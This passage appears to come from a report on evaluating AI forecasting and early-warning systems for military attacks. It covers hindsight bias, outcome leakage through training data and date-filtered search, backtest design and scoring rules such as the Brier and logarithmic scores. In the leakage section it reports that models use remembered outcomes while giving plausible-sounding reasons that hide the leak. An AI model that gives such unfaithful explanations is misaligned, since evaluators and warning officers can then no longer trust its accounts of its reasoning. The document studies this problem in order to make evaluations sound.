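A reader has less to check if the model admits what it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models independently, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

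Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second 10%. Of the 40 remaining questions, the first answers 20 wrongly, so a quarter of its 80 answers are wrong. The second answers four wrongly, or about 6% of its 64 answers. Readers need to consider accuracy alongside the hallucination rate, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

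The rate is an imperfect guide to how a model would behave in warning. A search-enabled model can look up many of the facts it would otherwise guess, and it can also make errors when it has documents, as the chatbot in the ship case apparently did by misreading them or inferring too much. The rate is still worth checking before choosing a model, because a model that guesses freely from memory may also guess when a search about a closed railway line finds nothing, and a warning officer would rather be told that no information was found.

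### Scoring whether readers can catch an error

The time a reader has to check a warning depends on how long the response takes as well as how soon the threat could arrive. If an attack could come in three days and a call-up takes two, the reader has one day to check. Evaluators should therefore score whether a reader can trace a warning to its evidence, and correct it, before someone has to take a step that is hard to reverse.

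Evaluators could give experienced analysts twenty machine-written warnings, with an hour to check each. Ten would contain one planted error each, and the other ten would be sound. The errors could include a misread document, a citation that doesn't support its sentence, or an inference presented as a fact. The evaluators would record how many errors the analysts found, how long they took, and how many sound warnings they rejected, since an analyst who rejected everything would catch every error. A second group should get the same warnings without links or stated alternatives, to show how much these features help.

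Checking can remove only some of a system's false alarms. The 50-pair system described earlier issued 54 warnings in a year, of which 52 were false alarms. Suppose half of those 52 rested on a factual error and readers caught 80% of the errors. About 31 false alarms would remain, and the share of warnings that were right would rise from 3.7% to about 6%. Of those 31, 26 would be accurate accounts of build-ups that did not end in war, which checking would not remove.

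The test should continue after the reader finds the error. Evaluators should tell the system which claim was wrong and see whether it lowers its probability by a sensible amount, or keeps the same number and gives new reasons for it. They should also check whether the correction reaches everyone who received the original warning, including people who saw only a summary, and whether it reaches the boarding party before they act.

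## Hindsight, leakage and tests on past crises

The tests proposed so far need many crises. Only three attacks occurred in a year among the 50 pairs of states that the system monitored, so evaluators who wait for new wars may need a decade to get a firm result. But there are dozens of past surprise attacks with known outcomes and published documents. An evaluator can give a model the documents, ask for a probability and score the answer the same day. Researchers call this a backtest, meaning that the model forecasts a past event as if the outcome were still unknown.

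But the evaluator knows the outcome, and the model often has access to it too. Comparing the model with the people who missed the attack is therefore unfair in two ways, because hindsight makes those people look foolish and access to the outcome makes the model look better than it is.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group didn't learn how the war ended and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, they gave a British victory a 33.8% chance.

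Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence stating the outcome. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four were false. Students who read that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the uninformed group. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with three other events. In all 24 comparisons the reported outcome seemed more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds.

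Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter, who had described the same effect in the signals before Pearl Harbor.

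In a second experiment, students learned the outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome still rose by 9.2 points. When other students had to guess how uninformed people had answered, the estimates rose by 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The third attempt also failed to replicate the result, but it may be an earlier version of the Brazilian study, since both examined a link with depressive symptoms and reported their results in nearly the same words. *Fifty Years of Hindsight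 Bias Research* (2025) describes evidence of the bias from many other experiments and real settings such as medicine and the courts. The bias is probably real, though its size in any one task is uncertain.

Hindsight can bias a backtest at several points. Someone who knows that the attack happened chooses the documents, decides which signs the model should have noticed, and judges whether its probability was reasonable. Suppose the evidence justified a forecast of 30%, and the model gave 30%. If knowing about the attack doubles the odds in a grader's mind, the grader will think 46% was right and mark the model down. For the same reason, Chan advised caution about after-the-fact explanations of warning failures.

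Warning graders about hindsight bias is unlikely to help, since *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that such warnings have no discernible effect. Using graders who don't know the outcome, or scoring rules fixed before anyone opens the file, is safer.

### Choosing only the disasters

A collection of famous surprises also leaves out the periods when similar signs appeared and nothing happened. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, examined this with declassified US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, to test the common belief that enough signs are always available before an intelligence failure. Their two cases were the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iranian revolution.

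The software looked for cables with unusual content, which might be signals, and for dates when the reporting as a whole changed, which might reveal a pattern. Neither was consistently more common before the failures than in earlier, quieter periods.

The study shows why odd reports from the months before a disaster prove little until someone has counted the odd reports in other years. It doesn't prove that there were no signals. An unusual cable may concern something trivial, and a routine-sounding report of troop trains could be a very good signal that the software would miss. Diplomatic cables also contain only part of what a government knows.

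*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a worse problem with scoring forecasts only on disasters. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by predicting one every time. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, although the supreme court later acquitted the scientists. A seismologist who expected more such trials would have good reason to raise the alarm after every tremor.

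In the formula given earlier for the expected Brier score, where *p* is the true chance of an attack and *q* is the forecast, the second term, (1 − *p*)*q*², is the penalty for predicting attacks that don't come. An evaluator who scores only the cases where an attack happened drops this term. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *q*)², is smallest when *q* is 1, whatever the value of *p*, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is 1% gets the best expected score by stating 100%.

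Suppose five of 100 crises end in an attack. A careful forecaster gives ten crises a 30% chance of attack, and three of those end in one. She gives the other 90 a 2% chance, and two of those end in an attack. An alarmist gives every crisis a 90% chance. On the five attacks alone, the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the careful forecaster 0.68, where lower is better. On all 100 crises, the alarmist scores 0.77 and the careful forecaster 0.04.

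Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 cases. They compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every forecast. Across all cases, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67), but across the highest 5% of outcomes it was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes an incentive for forecasters to dishonestly exaggerate the chance of an extreme event, because nobody checks the forecast if the event doesn't happen. Language model forecasts can be exaggerated even without any dishonesty. For example, a developer might try twenty prompts on Pearl Harbor, October 1973 and October 2023, and keep the one that gives the highest probabilities. This selects the most alarmist prompt.

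The distortion disappears if the evaluator groups cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by checking how many of the crises rated above 20% ended in an attack.

### The outcome is in the training data

Leakage is information from after the forecast date that reaches the model in a backtest. It can come from the model's training text, from its searches, or from the wording and choice of the questions.

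The simplest defence against leakage from the training text is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models without search, using 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had closed before all the models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The models' average Brier score, apparently without any instruction about dates, was 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.23 and 0.24, so the old questions were hardly any easier.

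Li and colleagues then told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between old and new questions overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. They suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make backtests on wars less reliable.

A leaky backtest can rank two models in the wrong order because it favours the one with the later training cutoff. The last quarter of 2024 fell before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23.

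Reading a model's explanation does not reliably reveal the leak. When the models wrote out their reasoning under the instruction, over 98% of the explanations did not refer to later events, but the gap remained. The gap was wider for models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067), although the reasoning models' explanations referred to later events slightly less often.

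Some leaks are obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to use only information up to a set date, gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications, which came after that date. Other leaks are impossible to identify. A Gemini model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, reasoning that such ceasefires are rare. A forecaster with no knowledge of 2023 could have written that, but so could a model that remembered the outcome and gave a plausible reason for it.

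Better prompts may help a model set aside what it learned after a given date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found both potential and limits in this approach, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results with two prompts based on recall. The gains were largest where the later knowledge was connected to the question only through cause and effect. This is encouraging because forecasting depends heavily on such connections, but prompts that outperform others may still let later knowledge affect the answers.

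The published training cutoff is also not an exact boundary. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a GPT-4o model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, its answer was that it knew of none. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. A system's standing instructions can also leak later information. Those of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated who had won the 2024 US election, although the model's training had ended in November 2024.

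### The search returns later pages

Most evaluators who let a model search in a backtest set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, they ran 10 to 20 date-limited queries and collected around 100 pages from Google and nearly as many from DuckDuckGo. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about what happened later.

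| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page strongly indicating the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page stating the answer | 41% | 55% |

The rating model's scores matched those of human raters exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by one step. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the filter clearly fails for a large share of questions.

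Search results can reveal later events in several ways. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 was updated with new launches until 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea was unchanged, but a box of related articles beside it announced a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The absence of an event from a page can also be informative. For a question from 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

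El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on forecasts with 93 questions from 2025, all later than the model's training. When given pages free of later information, the model had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages at all. When given only pages that strongly indicated or stated the outcome, it scored 0.108. Leakage would probably improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that stated the answer, and the model didn't have to find that page among dozens that didn't reveal the outcome.

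The gain from leakage could still be large enough to make a poor warning system look good. Suppose a system can foresee 30% of attacks without leaked answers, and its searches reveal the answer in 41% of cases. If it always uses the answer when it finds one, it will appear to foresee 59%.

Search engines can leak hindsight even when every page they return is old, because they rank pages by what people now find important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. In a warning test, a search for news from a border region could return pages about the town where the invasion later began at the top of the results. The model would then receive Wohlstetter's signals with much of the noise already removed.

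### The question gives away the answer

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the last leak with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't know the result yet. Backtests contain the same clue when they include only questions that have already been settled. If an evaluator in 2026 asks whether A will attack B before 2030 and already has the answer, A must have attacked. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had been settled early in this way or were otherwise trivial for a forecaster who knew when they would be settled.

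Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Questions in the set also contained shortcuts to the answer, and even simple classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

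The question "Will Egypt attack across the Suez Canal in the first week of October 1973?" has the same fault, since its precise place and date suggest that something happened there. Evaluators can avoid this by using one template, such as "Will A attack B in the next three months?", for every pair of states on a list and every quarter. They should also leave out any question whose period hasn't ended.

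### What the remedies leave open

A frozen archive addresses the search leak by limiting the model to copies of web pages that were saved before the outcome and can't be updated. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such archives, though they didn't test any. They note that one existing system ranks its saved pages with a live Google search, so present-day knowledge still influences the order. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword matching or older ranking software instead, which would probably find less. An archive also holds only what somebody thought worth saving, which is unlikely to include notices from provincial hospitals.

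Filtering out suspicious pages takes less work but introduces its own bias. A page updated after the attack may originally have said that war was unlikely. If the filter deletes the page, the model never sees the reassuring report that misled people at the time, so its task is easier than theirs was.

Testing a model only on crises that began after its training ended addresses the training leak. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because a model that doesn't change after release can't have been trained on anything later. The Iran war that began in February 2026 met this condition for the models then in use. But there are few such crises, and the newest models have the fewest. At three attacks a year, a model released four months ago can be tested on about one. A comparison between models can use only crises that began after the latest of their cutoffs.

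Claim-by-claim checking is meant to catch any leakage that remains. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split a model's explanation into single factual claims and find the earliest date at which each was public. They also run the model with different combinations of claims to estimate how much each one moved the forecast. Their leakage score is the share of the total influence that comes from claims that became public after the forecast date. If three claims move a forecast by 20, 5 and 5 points, and only the 20-point claim became public after that date, the score is 20/30, or 67%.

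Their system then removes the late claims, searches for replacements and makes a new forecast from the claims that passed. On 1,942 questions from before the models' training cutoffs, this cut leakage from 13.1% to 1.8% for Qwen3.5, from 8.9% to 1.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 4.7% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Brier scores rose by only 0.003 to 0.015. On questions from after the cutoffs, where only the search could leak, leakage was 17% to 18.5% with date-limited search alone and 2.7% to 4.2% with the checks added.

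Claim checking seems very useful against leaks from search, because a retrieved fact usually appears in the explanation. It is much weaker against leaks from memory, because it checks only the explanation. Li and colleagues found that forecasts benefited from remembered outcomes even when the explanations contained no leaked information. The model that makes the final forecast also still has its memory, even if its prompt contains only approved claims.

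None of these methods corrects for choosing only disasters. That requires *matched non-events*, which are crises that looked similar beforehand but did not end in an attack, such as the Soviet preparations against Poland in 1980. Kern and colleagues argue that a non-event has to be realistically imaginable, since otherwise every day without an attack would count as a success for intelligence. Evaluators should select these cases with a rule that uses only information available at the time, such as including every occasion on which a state moved more than 50,000 troops to a disputed border. If evaluators choose by impression, hindsight bias will make the crises that ended peacefully look calmer than they were, and the evaluators will pick easy cases.

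Even a good rule for selecting crises leaves some problems. If an adversary cancels an attack at the last moment, the case will count as a non-event, although a warning would have been right. And if evaluators match one peaceful crisis to each attack, half the test cases end in war, when the true share may be one in twenty. A model that starts from a 50% chance of war could do well on the test and then raise constant false alarms in use. It is better to include every crisis that meets the rule, or to weight the cases to restore the true proportion.

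### Can a model take a test on Pearl Harbor or 1973?

Pearl Harbor and the 1973 attack on Israel cannot test a model's foresight. Any large model has learned about both from many books and articles, and telling it to forget them will not work. Changing the names hardly helps, because a story about aircraft carriers that go silent before a Sunday morning raid on an island harbour is still recognisable. Filtering search results by date does not help either, since there was no web in 1941 or 1973 and every page about the attacks was published after they happened.

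The only test free of hindsight would use a model trained entirely on text from before the attack. Zhang and colleagues mention that researchers have worked on dividing training text by date. But a model limited to text from before December 1941 would have much less to learn from than a current one, so its score would be weak evidence of how well a system that a government might use today would perform.

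The old cases can still test skills for which the right answers don't depend on the outcome. An evaluator could give a model the Israeli reports from the first week of October 1973 and ask it to date each event, sort completed steps from announced ones, and identify which reports share a source. Human coders can check the answers, and a model that fails on such well-known material is unlikely to do better on an obscure crisis.

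Altered files could show how a model weighs evidence. The evaluator might remove the hurried departure of the Soviet families, or add a second report of it copied from the first, and see how far the probability moves. Memory of the real outcome affects the model's answer in every version, so the difference between two probabilities is more informative than either one alone. The difference is still imperfect, because a model that already puts the probability of war near 100% may hardly change it. Invented crises avoid this problem, as long as they don't follow a real one too closely.

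Fischhoff's design would also work well with an invented crisis. Evaluators could tell some copies of the model that the crisis ended in war and others that it ended peacefully, then ask all of them to judge the evidence as if they had not been told the outcome. If the two groups gave different answers, the model would have a hindsight bias and should not grade other models' warnings when it has access to the outcome.

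### Which backtests should count

A backtest should count as evidence of foresight only if it prevents all three kinds of leakage. The crises must begin after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated training cutoff. The documents must come from an archive saved before the outcome, and present-day knowledge must not influence their ranking. The questions must come from a fixed template or from people who wrote them at the time. The test must also include crises that did not end in war, selected by the same rule as those that did.

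Evaluators should also look for signs of remaining leakage. They can plot the model's scores by date. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's Brier score jumped by about 0.13 at its training cutoff and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its own, later cutoff. A jump at each model's own cutoff, while human scores on the same questions stay level, is strong evidence of leakage. To check the search, evaluators can run the model with the live web and then with the archive. If the model does much better with the live web, someone should read the pages that made the difference.

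These conditions will disqualify most backtests on famous wars and leave small samples of recent crises, many of them minor. Such samples are too small to establish whether a system catches 40% of attacks or 60%. Adding leaky cases would make the result more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Developers can still use leaky tests to find faults, such as a query that returns nothing or a misread date, but they should not publish the scores as forecasting results.

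## How to score a record of warnings

A year of forecasting produces a record of hits, misses, false alarms and correct non-warnings. The share of correct forecasts summarizes that record poorly when the event is rare, as weather forecasters learned in 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued regular forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) presents the results in a table.

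| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%, of his forecasts were right. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle called Finley's figure "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

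The hit rate and the false-alarm ratio describe the record better. Finley forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. Neither figure means much alone because there is a trade-off between them.

Gilbert proposed a score that combines them, now known as the critical success index. It divides the number of hits by the number of times Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred: 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. Correct forecasts of no tornado don't count, so a forecaster who never warns scores zero. Gilbert calculated that 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would have produced 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from the numerator and denominator lowers the score to 0.216.

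The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523 for Finley's record. He derived this score by imagining that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser had made the rest. Finley's record is what we would expect if the infallible forecaster had made 52% of them.

The next table applies these scores to the system that watched 50 pairs of hostile states for a year. The system made 2,600 weekly decisions, including two hits, one miss and 52 false alarms.

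| | Finley | 50-pair system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct forecasts | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| Same, for never warning | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Hit rate | 55% | 67% |
| False-alarm ratio | 72% | 96% |
| Critical success index | 0.228 | 0.036 |
| Peirce skill score | 0.523 | 0.647 |

The last two scores rank the two records in opposite order. Gilbert objected that his own ratio depends on how common the event is. With Finley's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the critical success index for the 50 pairs would have been 0.023, which is lower than the system's.

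Peirce's score has a different fault, in that it gives false alarms too little weight when events are rare. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research group, notes that the score then approaches the hit rate. Among the 50 pairs, each attack caught adds 1/3 to the score and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,597, so catching one attack offsets about 866 false alarms. Few governments would keep reading warnings from a system that caught all three attacks but raised 519 false alarms, yet that system would score 0.80.

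CAWCR also lists scores designed for rare events. One of them, the symmetric extremal dependence index, uses the logarithms of the hit and false-alarm rates. It gives Finley 0.75 and the 50-pair system 0.84. Cutting the system's false alarms from 52 to five would raise this index to 0.89 but hardly change Peirce's score. With only three attacks, though, any score is uncertain. If the system had caught one attack instead of two, with the same 52 false alarms, the index would fall to 0.59.

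### The Brier score and the price of errors

These scores treat a warning as a yes or a no, while the Brier score uses the probability itself. A system that assigns 0% to all 2,600 pair-weeks has a squared error of 1 for each of the three attacks and 0 for every other pair-week, so its score is 3/2,600 = 0.00115.

Suppose the 50-pair system says 4% in the 54 weeks when it warns and 0% in the rest. Its score is

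(2 × 0.96² + 52 × 0.04² + 1)/2,600 = 0.00113.

By this measure, a system that gave notice of two attacks out of three is about 2% better than one that never said anything.

This example assumes that a missed attack causes a loss of 1,000 units, that each alarm causes a loss of 5, and that an alarm averts the whole loss from an attack. The silent system misses all three attacks and loses 3,000 units. The warning system loses 270 on its 54 alarms and 1,000 on the attack it missed, or 1,270 in total. A perfect system would raise only three alarms and lose 15, so the warnings achieve 58% of the possible reduction in losses.

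The assumption that an alarm averts the whole loss is generous, but the warning system still costs less than silence as long as an alarm averts more than 13.5% of the loss. If each alarm cost 40 units instead of 5, however, the system would cost 3,160 units in total, more than silence.

Using the Brier score amounts to assuming that users' cost-loss thresholds, *c*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose each user acts when the forecast is above their threshold, and set the loss at 1, so that acting costs *c*. If an attack follows a forecast of *q*, every user with a threshold above *q* has failed to act and loses 1 − *c* more than necessary. The average over all users is (1 − *q*)²/2. If no attack comes, every user with a threshold below *q* has wasted *c*, and the average is *q*²/2. Both averages are exactly half the Brier score.

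The Brier score therefore measures the average harm to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For 96% of these users, a forecast of 4% is no better than a forecast of zero, because they would not act on either. But most users of strategic warning have low thresholds (0.5% in the example), because a precaution usually costs much less than a war. Two systems whose Brier scores differ by only 0.00002 can therefore differ greatly in value to them.

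The problem gets worse when a test mixes rare and common events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions on events that are 50% likely and 50 on events that are 5% likely. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at predicting the common ones scores about 0.10, and would win with the lower score.

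### Separating calibration from discrimination

The Brier score splits into three parts, which show more clearly why it barely moved. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and for each group find how often the event happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, so it measures how well the forecasts separate dangerous weeks from quiet ones. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

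The 50-pair system has a calibration error of 0.3 millionths, a resolution of 27 millionths and an uncertainty of 1,153 millionths. Nearly all of the score comes from the uncertainty, which reflects how rare attacks are and which the system can't influence. Evaluators should report the three parts separately and compare systems only on the same set of cases.

A worse forecast can even have better calibration. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecast that gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give five favourites 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. If one of the favourites wins, 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance have become pope, so this forecast is less well calibrated, although it was plainly more useful. It does get a lower, and therefore better, Brier score, at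 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome that the forecaster rated at 50% adds 1 bit to the total, one rated at 25% adds 2 bits, and lower totals are better. Like the Brier score, it is a proper score. The same averaging over users produces it if each threshold *c* is weighted in proportion to 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%.

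An attack that a system rated at 0% adds an infinite number of bits to its total, so the silent system and the 50-pair system would both get the worst possible score. Suppose instead that the 50-pair system assigns a probability of 0.04% in the weeks when it doesn't warn, which is about how often attacks occurred in those weeks. Its total for the year is then 25.1 bits, compared with 33.6 bits for a rival that assigns the overall base rate of 0.115% every week. The warnings improve the total by 25%, compared with 2% on the Brier score.

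The difference of 8.5 bits means that the year's events were about 360 times (2^8.5) as probable under the system's forecasts as under the base rate, because each bit doubles the likelihood ratio.

The score penalizes confident misses heavily. If the system had given a probability of one in a million in the quiet weeks, the attack it missed would have added 20 bits instead of 11, raising its total to 32.3. That one overconfident forecast would have cancelled most of the gain from two good warnings. The Brier score would hardly have changed. This heavy penalty seems right for warning, where unfounded reassurance is the most dangerous error, but it also lets a single case decide the ranking.

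Many evaluators limit the damage by raising any forecast below a set minimum to that minimum. A minimum of 0.1% is far too high here, because it nearly equals the base rate and would erase the difference between a quiet border and an average one. A minimum of about 0.001% would be safer.

Whichever score is used, a particular user still needs a calculation of costs. The usual way to present one, according to CAWCR, is to plot the saving as a share of the perfect system's saving, for every ratio of cost to loss. An airline and a defence ministry can then each find the value for their own ratio.

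### True probabilities from simulated worlds

All these scores compare a probability with a single outcome. If a model assigns a 3% chance to an attack and no attack comes, we can't tell whether the true chance was 3% or 0.3%. We could find out by replaying history many times, which is possible in a simulation.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used three simulators: an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, a strategy game in which five computer-played civilisations trade and fight, and a model of an epidemic. They ran each world to a certain moment, saved it, and wrote a report on its state and history. Twenty-four language models read the reports and forecast what would happen next. Lee and colleagues then restarted each game world 1,000 times from the saved moment with different random numbers. An event that happened in 15 of the 1,000 runs had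 a true probability of about 1.5%.

They scored events with a true probability of 5% or less separately, in "excess bits". This is the expected logarithmic score of the forecast minus the score of the true probability, *q*:

*q* log₂(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*)),

where *f* is the forecast. If the true chance is 5%, a forecast of 0.1% costs 0.21 excess bits and a forecast of 20% costs 0.14, so the false reassurance is the worse error. On the Brier score, the forecast of 20% would be about nine times as bad as the forecast of 0.1%.

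| Rare events | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Average forecast, lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat a constant 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the base rate from other worlds | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Every model overestimated rare events. The constant 5% forecast is a somewhat unfair comparison, because whoever chose it knew that every true probability in the set was 5% or lower. The base rate forecast had no such advantage, yet it still beat most models in the strategy game, where many questions concerned wars, conquests and alliances. In the city simulator, more capable models overestimated less.

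The nine models that beat the base rate in the strategy game were the ones with the lowest forecasts overall, so they don't seem to have understood rare events better. Their low forecasts hurt them on questions whose answers were less one-sided. On 50 events that were at least 95% likely, no model did better than a constant forecast of 50%. Alarmism alone therefore doesn't explain the models' errors. They had little idea which events were likely in the game's world, and their forecasts tracked the true probabilities less closely than the base rates did.

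Lee and colleagues also told the models one new fact, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked them to forecast again. Where the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the models misjudged the size of the change so often that, on average, their forecasts were no better than before.

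These results probably exaggerate how bad the models are. The true probabilities depend on everything in the saved game, but the models had only a report, so some error was unavoidable. Still, a standard epidemic formula using only the report beat most of the models at forecasting infections without vaccination, so part of the error was avoidable. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings where these were adjustable, and answered up to 50 questions at once. They had no search tool, so the test didn't measure whether a model could find the evidence it needs.

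Simulated worlds are also simpler than real ones, and nobody has shown that the overestimates carry over to wars. But the models made another error in both the strategy game and historical data on US measles cases, where they underestimated how far quantities could grow over long periods.

If the bias does carry over, a model could turn true chances of 1.5% into forecasts of 5% or more, which would put many quiet borders above a 4% threshold. But evaluators could correct the bias as long as the model still ranks dangerous cases above quiet ones. They could fit a correction to one period's forecasts and test it on the next.

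### Lead time, repeats and near misses

Finley's critics soon saw that counting hits and misses leaves out much of what makes a warning useful. In 1891 H. H. Clayton wrote that a full account of a forecaster's success would also cover lead time and the event's duration, intensity and importance to the community. The standard scores still omit most of these.

Lead time is the most important omission. Suppose one of the 50-pair system's two hits came a month before the attack and the other came the day before. If a month's notice averts 80% of the loss and a day's notice averts 10%, the losses after the two warnings are 200 and 900, and the yearly cost rises from 1,270 to 2,370. That is still less than the 3,000 for issuing no warnings, but the saving falls from 1,730 to 630.

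Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, built lead time into a score for software that monitors machines and computer networks for faults. They draw a time window around each fault and count only the earliest alarm within it. An alarm near the start of the window earns almost full marks, and the value falls to zero by the end. An alarm shortly after the window loses less than one far from any fault. Alternative weightings raise the penalty for misses or for false alarms. A detector that never sounds an alarm scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

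Most of this would suit strategic warning, but the window would not. The window is centred on the fault, so an alarm at the moment of failure still earns about 0.85 out of 1. That may be reasonable for a machine that an engineer can switch off, but a government that hears of an attack as it begins has had no strategic warning. For strategic warning, the window should close as many days before the attack as the user needs to respond.

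A score that rewards early warning also rewards constant warning, unless it penalizes every week of alert. With such a penalty, warning about all 50 pairs throughout the year would mean 2,600 weeks of alert and a penalty of 2,600 × 5 = 13,000, more than four times the penalty for never warning.

Repeats also affect the count of false alarms. If the 52 false alarms came from 13 build-ups that each lasted four weeks, and the two hits were separate episodes, then 13 of 15 episodes were false, or 87% instead of 96%. Both figures are useful because the number of episodes shows how often an official hears a new alarm, and the number of weeks shows how long she pays for precautions. *Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (2026), a draft methodology for testing network-monitoring software, also includes scoring by episode.

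An attack that comes later than forecast normally counts against the forecaster twice, as a false alarm in the month of the warning and a miss in the month of the attack. Marwan's warning of May 1973 would be counted this way. The ranked probability score is fairer because it scores cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that the attack has come by the end of each month.

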